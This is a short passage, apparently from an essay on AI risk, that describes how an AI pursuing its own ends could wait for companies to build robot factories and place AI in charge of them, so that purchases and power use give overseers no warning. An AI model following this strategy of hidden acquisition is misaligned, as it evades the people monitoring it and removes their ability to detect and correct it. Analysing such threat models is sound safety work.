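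An AI that wanted robot factories for its own ends might also wait for companies to build them. If companies do so for ordinary commercial reasons, as Binder expects, and put AI in charge of running the factories, the AI would not have to queue for machinery. Purchases and power use would then give no warning, because the companies would have bought everything openly and for themselves.
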